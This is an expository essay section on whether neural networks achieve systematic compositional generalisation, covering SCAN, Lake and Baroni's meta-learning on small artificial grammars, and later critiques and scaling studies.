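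Newer models can answer more multi-step questions without writing out the steps. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* asked, for example, which element's atomic number is the age at which Tesla died (86, so radon). Answering immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions right, while Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. The facts were all real and may have appeared together in training, so this test doesn't show that the models could combine facts they had only seen separately.

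The ability also appears late in training on ordinary text. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested whether transformers with eight billion weights, trained on a trillion tokens, could report a person's birth year by following one link to someone born in the same year. All the facts were in the prompt, so the errors could not come from facts being stored at the wrong depth. The models were right only about half the time, compared with a third for guessing, and 500 tokens of background text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

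Special training can narrow the gap between answering immediately and writing out the reasoning first. A method in *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026) did nearly as well as written reasoning on two-step questions while using less compute, and did better than other methods that don't write out the reasoning.

The clearest measurements on leading models concern single facts. Calderon and colleagues found that when models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. The gains were especially large for reversed questions and obscure facts.

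Writing out intermediate steps probably helps less directly with a reversed fact than with a two-step question. The model has learned each step from *Imagine* to Yoko Ono in the direction it needs, but a model that has learned only who Tom Cruise's mother is has not learned to go from Mary Lee Pfeiffer to her son. It can list actors who might fit and recall each one's mother, which works only if Tom Cruise is on the list.

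## Did training on many small grammars meet the systematicity challenge?

In the experiments on reversed and two-step facts, networks could use what they had learned mainly in the ways they had practised. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had found the same pattern with verbs some years earlier, and it eventually led them to a training method in which networks practise generalising.

### "Jump twice"

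*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) tested recurrent networks on SCAN, a collection of 20,910 simple commands. A network reads a command such as "jump left" and has to write out the actions, here LTURN JUMP. The verbs "walk", "run", "look" and "jump" can appear in the same places in a command.

When Lake and Baroni picked the training commands at random, the networks did very well. After training on 80% of the commands, the best network scored 99.8% on the rest. Another scored about 93% after training on only 4%.

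In a harder test, the training set contained all kinds of commands with other verbs, but "jump" appeared only as a command by itself. The networks then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice" and "jump opposite left and run twice". The best network got 1.2% right. This tests what Hadley called strong systematicity, because "jump" and "twice" were both familiar words, but "jump" had never appeared next to "twice" or "and".

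The same test with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave a best score of 90.3%. The action LTURN also occurs in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left", so the networks had been trained to output it as part of longer sequences, whereas they had been trained to output JUMP only as a complete answer. Marcus's argument about output units predicts the failure on "jump", because every longer training sequence trained the unit for JUMP to stay off. The errors were strange even with "turn left", and one network handled "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

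A few examples of "jump" in longer commands helped, but less than they would help a person. With eight such commands in training, the best network scored 38.3% on the remaining "jump" commands, and with 32 it scored 88.4%.

Later recurrent networks did somewhat better on the "jump" test but still failed it, averaging 12.5% according to *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019). A high score on SCAN is not conclusive. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) reversed the task, so that networks had to work out the command from the actions. They found that models that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on this version.

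### A new grammar in every example

Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, returned to the problem with a method they call meta-learning for compositionality. *Meta-learning* means training a network on many small learning tasks so that it becomes better at learning new ones. Here each task is a tiny artificial language:

1. A program makes up a grammar. Four words stand for colours, and three others stand for rules, such as "repeat the colour before this word three times".
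2. The program writes 14 example instructions in this language, with their answers as rows of coloured discs. It also writes several queries.
3. A small transformer, with about 1.4 million weights, receives a query together with all the examples as one long input, and outputs a row of discs.
4. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to make the correct row more probable.
5. The program moves on to another grammar, in which the same words mean something else.

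Training uses 100,000 grammars. "Dax" can mean red in one grammar and stand for a rule in the next, so the weights cannot store a single meaning for it. The network has to infer each word's meaning from the examples in its input. During testing, the network receives a new grammar and its weights stay fixed.

The grammar that Lake and Baroni used to compare the network with people has rules like these (the colours varied from person to person):

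| Example | Answer |
|---|---|
| dax | red |
| wif | green |
| lug | blue |
| zup | yellow |
| dax fep | red red red |
| wif blicket dax | green red green |
| dax kiki lug | blue red |
| wif blicket dax kiki lug | blue green red green |

"Fep" repeats the colour before it three times, "blicket" puts the first colour on both sides of the second, and "kiki" swaps what is on its left and right. The last example shows that "kiki" applies after "blicket". Like "jump" in SCAN, "zup" appears only by itself.

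In the query "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep", the left part, "dax blicket zup", gives red yellow red. The right part, "zup fep", gives yellow yellow yellow. "Kiki" puts the right part first, so the answer is yellow yellow yellow red yellow red.

Twenty-five people with no special training answered 80.7% of such queries correctly. The network from the best training run answered all of them correctly when it gave its most probable answer each time. When the experimenters sampled answers from the probabilities it assigned, 82.4% were correct. On queries whose answers were longer than any in the examples, people scored 72.5% and the network scored 77.8%.

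Lake and Baroni also trained the same kind of transformer in the usual way, on only the 14 examples from the test grammar. It failed every query in all ten runs. Because the design was the same, the improvement came from practice with other grammars.

The close match between 82.4% and 80.7% is less impressive because the network was trained to make errors about as often as people do. In a fifth of the training queries, Lake and Baroni replaced the correct answer with a typical human mistake, such as writing one disc for every word. They also trained a version, which they call algebraic, on correct answers only.

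### Shuffled verbs

Lake and Baroni then applied the method to SCAN and to COGS, the benchmark in which models translate sentences into logical formulas. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers.

| Test | Standard training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, "jump" seen only by itself | 99.27 | 0.22 |
| SCAN, new combination "around right" | 51.13 | 0.04 |
| SCAN, new combination "opposite right" | 100.00 | 0.06 |
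| COGS, familiar words in new uses | 6.08 | 0.87 |

Each of these benchmarks has only one language, so Lake and Baroni created variety by shuffling the meanings of words. For example, "jump" might mean LOOK in one training task, and "walk" might mean JUMP in another.

Shuffling solves the "jump" problem because the network then sees "jump twice" in training, though with the wrong meaning, and writes JUMP in the middle of long sequences. The weights connected to the word and the action therefore get the training they lacked in the 2017 experiment. Shuffling also trains the network to treat all the verbs alike. Sharing weights between slots has a similar purpose but guarantees equal treatment, which shuffling only encourages.

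Shuffling words did not help with longer or more complex sentences. The network got every answer wrong on SCAN commands that needed longer action sequences than those in training and on the three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS.

### Familiar rules under new names

Lake and Baroni released their trained networks, and two teams have tested them further. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025) first checked how new the test grammars were. Lake and Baroni had set aside 200 grammars that matched none of those in training, but a grammar could count as new even if it only gave familiar rules different names. When Woydt and colleagues ignored the names, 179 of the 200 had a set of three rules that also occurred together in training. On these grammars, the network might do well by recognising a familiar set of rules and matching each word to its rule.

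This weakens the evidence from the 200 grammars but not the comparison with people. For the grammar used in that comparison, Lake and Baroni removed every training grammar that matched it under any renaming of words and colours. The comparison grammar's three rules could still occur separately in training.

Woydt and colleagues also gave the network each test query ten times. On the three grammars where it did worst, it answered 41%, 52% and 54% correctly. In the worst case, only one example used the rule for repeating something twice, and that example also used the rule for repeating three times. The network often repeated things three times instead of twice.

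These scores come from the three worst grammars, so they are weak evidence of typical performance. Judging by its file name, the network was the version that had learned to imitate human mistakes. Even a perfectly trained copy of that version would be wrong about a fifth of the time, but that error rate is too low to explain a score of 41%.

### One hundred new queries

Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the version trained on correct answers only. They kept the examples from the human experiment and generated 100 new queries with Lake and Baroni's program. They tried each query with every possible assignment of colours to words. The network solved 51 queries under every assignment, 24 under some and 25 under none.

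The 24 partly solved queries are the clearest evidence that the network is not systematic, because no way of ordering the rules explains why a network would solve a query when "dax" is red and fail it when "dax" is blue. Some of the other 25 queries may be ambiguous, since the examples leave the order of the rules open in some instructions. A network that always chose a different but reasonable order would score zero on such a query and still be consistent.

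Goodale and Mascarenhas looked more closely at the query worked out above, "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep". The network gave the intended answer under 46% of the assignments, or 70% if we also accept the reading in which "blicket" surrounds everything to its right. Lake suggested to them that the fixed order of the examples might explain the errors. Shuffling the examples raised these figures to 64% and 86%, so their order affected the answers when it should not have.

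In the original experiment, the network had solved a very similar query, "zup blicket zup kiki zup fep". That query could not have revealed this error, because its answer is six yellow discs whichever part comes first and whichever reading one chooses.

Accuracy on the query with "dax" also depended on which colour appeared only by itself in the examples. The table gives the percentage of intended answers.

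| Colour seen only by itself | Examples in fixed order | Examples shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 62.1 | 73.5 |
| Blue | 56.1 | 59.7 |
| Red | 53.8 | 75.8 |
| Purple | 50.3 | 69.0 |
| Pink | 38.5 | 67.4 |
| Yellow | 16.1 | 41.4 |

The colours are arbitrary labels, so exchanging two of them throughout should not change accuracy. This is permutation equivariance applied to colours instead of slots. Training on 100,000 random assignments brought the network closer to equivariance but did not make it exactly equivariant.

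### Once, four times and nine times

In another test, Goodale and Mascarenhas changed how many times "fep" repeats a colour. The rules in training had always produced between two and eight discs. Within that range, the network's accuracy fell as the number of repetitions rose. It failed completely with one repetition and with nine, where it could not even copy an answer already among its examples.

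The failure with a single repetition is the more surprising of the two, because one repetition just leaves the colour as it is. With nine repetitions, the answer is longer than any the network produced in training, and Lake and Baroni had already reported that it failed on longer answers in SCAN.

Goodale and Mascarenhas also retrained the network without rules that produce four discs. It could no longer reliably repeat a colour four times, although its training included shorter and longer repetitions. When they made all lengths from two to eight equally common in training, the network had trouble generalising at all. Success on these grammars thus depends heavily on details of the training set unrelated to the rules.

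### In the network's defence

People also get about a fifth of their answers wrong on this task. A network that matches human accuracy could reasonably count as "human-like", even if it is not perfectly systematic. Goodale and Mascarenhas reply that human errors can come from distraction or other circumstances, while the underlying ability remains systematic. They also point out that they tested the version trained only on correct answers, so its errors were not imitations of human ones.

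Neither team gave the new queries to people, so we don't know how people would do on them. Goodale and Mascarenhas expect that people who had seen a colour repeated three and five times would have no difficulty with four. That seems very likely, but they argue that Lake and Baroni should have to test it because Lake and Baroni made the original claim.

Within a limited family of grammars, the network did a good deal that earlier networks could not. The transformer with standard training failed every query, while the one that practised on many small grammars solved 51 new queries under every assignment, using a word it had seen only once and by itself.

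Lake and Baroni had acknowledged this limit. They wrote that their method works when a new grammar resembles those in training, and that meta-learning alone would not let a standard network generalise further. The failures with one and nine repetitions confirm this. The partly solved queries are more damaging, because they used only familiar rules and came from Lake and Baroni's own program.

Irie and Lake (2024) make the broader case for the method in *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, though they do not discuss these critics' experiments. They argue that researchers have underestimated networks because standard training neither rewards systematic generalisation nor lets networks practise it. They accept that a network trained to combine parts in one kind of problem will probably not do so in a very different kind. To address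 this, they suggest training larger models on a wider range of problems.

Ordinary text may already provide some of this practice. When a document introduces a new term and then uses it in a new combination a few lines later, a language model predicting the next word has to do something similar to the disc task. Irie and Lake think this may explain part of the success of large language models, but they add that rare combinations may need additional training.

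### Language models and grid puzzles

In 2023, Lake and Baroni tried GPT-4 on their task, with the examples in its prompt. Goodale and Mascarenhas report that it answered 58% of the queries correctly. They take this as a sign that broad training does not by itself produce systematic behaviour, since GPT-4 had presumably encountered a very wide range of tasks.

*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied Lake and Baroni's method to visual puzzles and compared the result with newer language models. Each puzzle shows one or two coloured objects on a 10 × 10 grid. An object's shape, its colour and the presence of a particular neighbour can each signal a change. In one puzzle, the shape means "rotate clockwise", the colour means "move one cell to the right" and the neighbour means "grow to the left". These meanings differ from puzzle to puzzle, like the meanings of "dax" and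 "fep".

In the main test, a model sees six examples of single changes and six examples of two changes together, then has to apply all three changes at once. In an easier version, it sees three examples of the full combination. A small transformer with 5.7 million weights was trained on about 83,000 such puzzles, and the test puzzles used combinations of changes that were not in its training. The table gives the percentage of grids that each model got completely right.

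| Model | Examples of the full combination | Examples of one or two changes only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.3 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1 | 2.7 |
| o3-mini, low setting | 64.0 | 0.5 |
| Puzzle model with 8 billion weights | 95.7 | 0.7 |
| The same, with further training on the test examples | – | 78.2 |
| Small transformer with practice | 99.9 | 78.3 |

The small transformer averaged 86.7% over four ways of splitting the puzzles into training and test sets. It scored 88.1% on a more varied set, with more directions of movement and more colours. The method therefore works outside language, and at least a modest increase in variety did not lower its score.

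However, this was a new network, trained separately from the one that had learned the grammars. The result shows that the same kind of practice can work in a second domain, but not that practice in one domain carries over to another. The network also depended on examples that combined two changes. Without them, its average accuracy fell from 86.7% to 21.0%, so it was mostly extending pairs to triples.

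The comparison with general language models favours the small transformer, which was trained on puzzles of exactly this type. Such training seems to matter far more than size here, because the puzzle model with eight billion weights improved from 0.7% to 78.2% after brief training on the examples that came with the test puzzles. The general models in the table date from 2024 and early 2025, and GPT-4's 58% is older, so none of these scores is a good guide to what the models of late 2026 can do.

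### Scale without special practice

Networks may not need this kind of practice if they are large enough and see enough different tasks. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (Redhardt, Akram and Schug, 2025) tested this with fully connected networks, which have the least built-in structure.

Their tasks combine a few *modules* from a larger collection. Each module k is a grid of numbers Θ_k. A task selects some modules, gives each a strength z_k and adds them up to make a small network:

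f(x) = Ω ReLU(Σ_k z_k Θ_k x)

Here ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and Ω is a final set of weights that all tasks share. The network being trained receives x and a description of the task, and has to produce the same output as f. With 16 modules and three per task, there are 560 possible selections, even before the strengths vary. The researchers left many of the tasks out of training and tested the network on them.

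The networks generalised better to these new tasks when they were trained on more tasks and when they were larger. The number of training tasks needed for good results rose much more slowly than the number of possible tasks. The form of the task description made little difference once the networks were large enough. With 16 modules, the fit to the correct outputs on new tasks was at least 0.95 out of 1 for all six kinds of description, which included sentences and sets of worked examples.

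A larger network also has more room to memorise, so this improvement was not a foregone conclusion. Redhardt and colleagues explain it by comparing how many units the two solutions need. Memorising every combination takes exponentially more units as tasks combine more modules. They prove that a network can instead compute the general rule, to within an error ε, with a number of units proportional to

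1/√ε + M

where M is the number of modules. Doubling the modules thus at most doubles the units needed. The theorem shows that a compact solution exists, but not that gradient descent will find it.

Scale was enough for generalisation only when every module appeared in training and every group of modules sometimes appeared with modules outside it. SCAN's "jump" breaks the second condition because it appears only by itself. In Hadley's terms, these experiments are evidence for weak systematicity at scale, not for the strong systematicity that the "jump" test requires.

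These results agree with those of Uselis and colleagues in vision more than the two titles suggest, because Redhardt and colleagues add new combinations to the data rather than more examples of old ones.

### Whether it behaves systematically, and why

Lake and Baroni wrote in 2023 that they "successfully address Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge". This involves two claims, one about how their network behaves and one about what explains that behaviour. The evidence for the first is mixed. With the right training, a standard transformer can follow many new instructions that earlier networks could not, but its success still depends on the names of colours and the order of examples.

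The second claim bears more directly on the original argument, which was about why minds are always systematic. The transformer's design cannot explain the network's systematicity, because the same design produced one network that failed every query and another that solved them all, depending on training. Lake and Baroni also attribute the network's abilities to its training data rather than its architecture.

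The training could still explain systematicity. Woydt and colleagues note that a single systematic network would not contradict Fodor and Pylyshyn, but a training method that reliably produced such networks would. It therefore matters that the perfect score came from the most systematic of ten runs.

Redhardt and colleagues' experiments offer a partial explanation of another kind. When their networks generalised, a linear decoder could recover from the hidden vectors which modules a new task used and how strongly. This suggests that the networks represented the parts of each task separately, even when the task description had mixed them together. This finding helps explain how a successful network works, but not why all minds would come to work that way.

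Practice can explain why people are systematic only if they have had the right kind of practice. Lake and Baroni concede that no child learns from thousands of artificial grammars, but they think that constantly learning new words and using them at once could serve the same purpose. They cite evidence that pre-school children can combine two operations in a way that infants cannot. This would fit an ability that grows with experience, but it would fit one that matures with age equally well. Irie and Lake know of no network that has succeeded with this method after training on anything like a child's experience.
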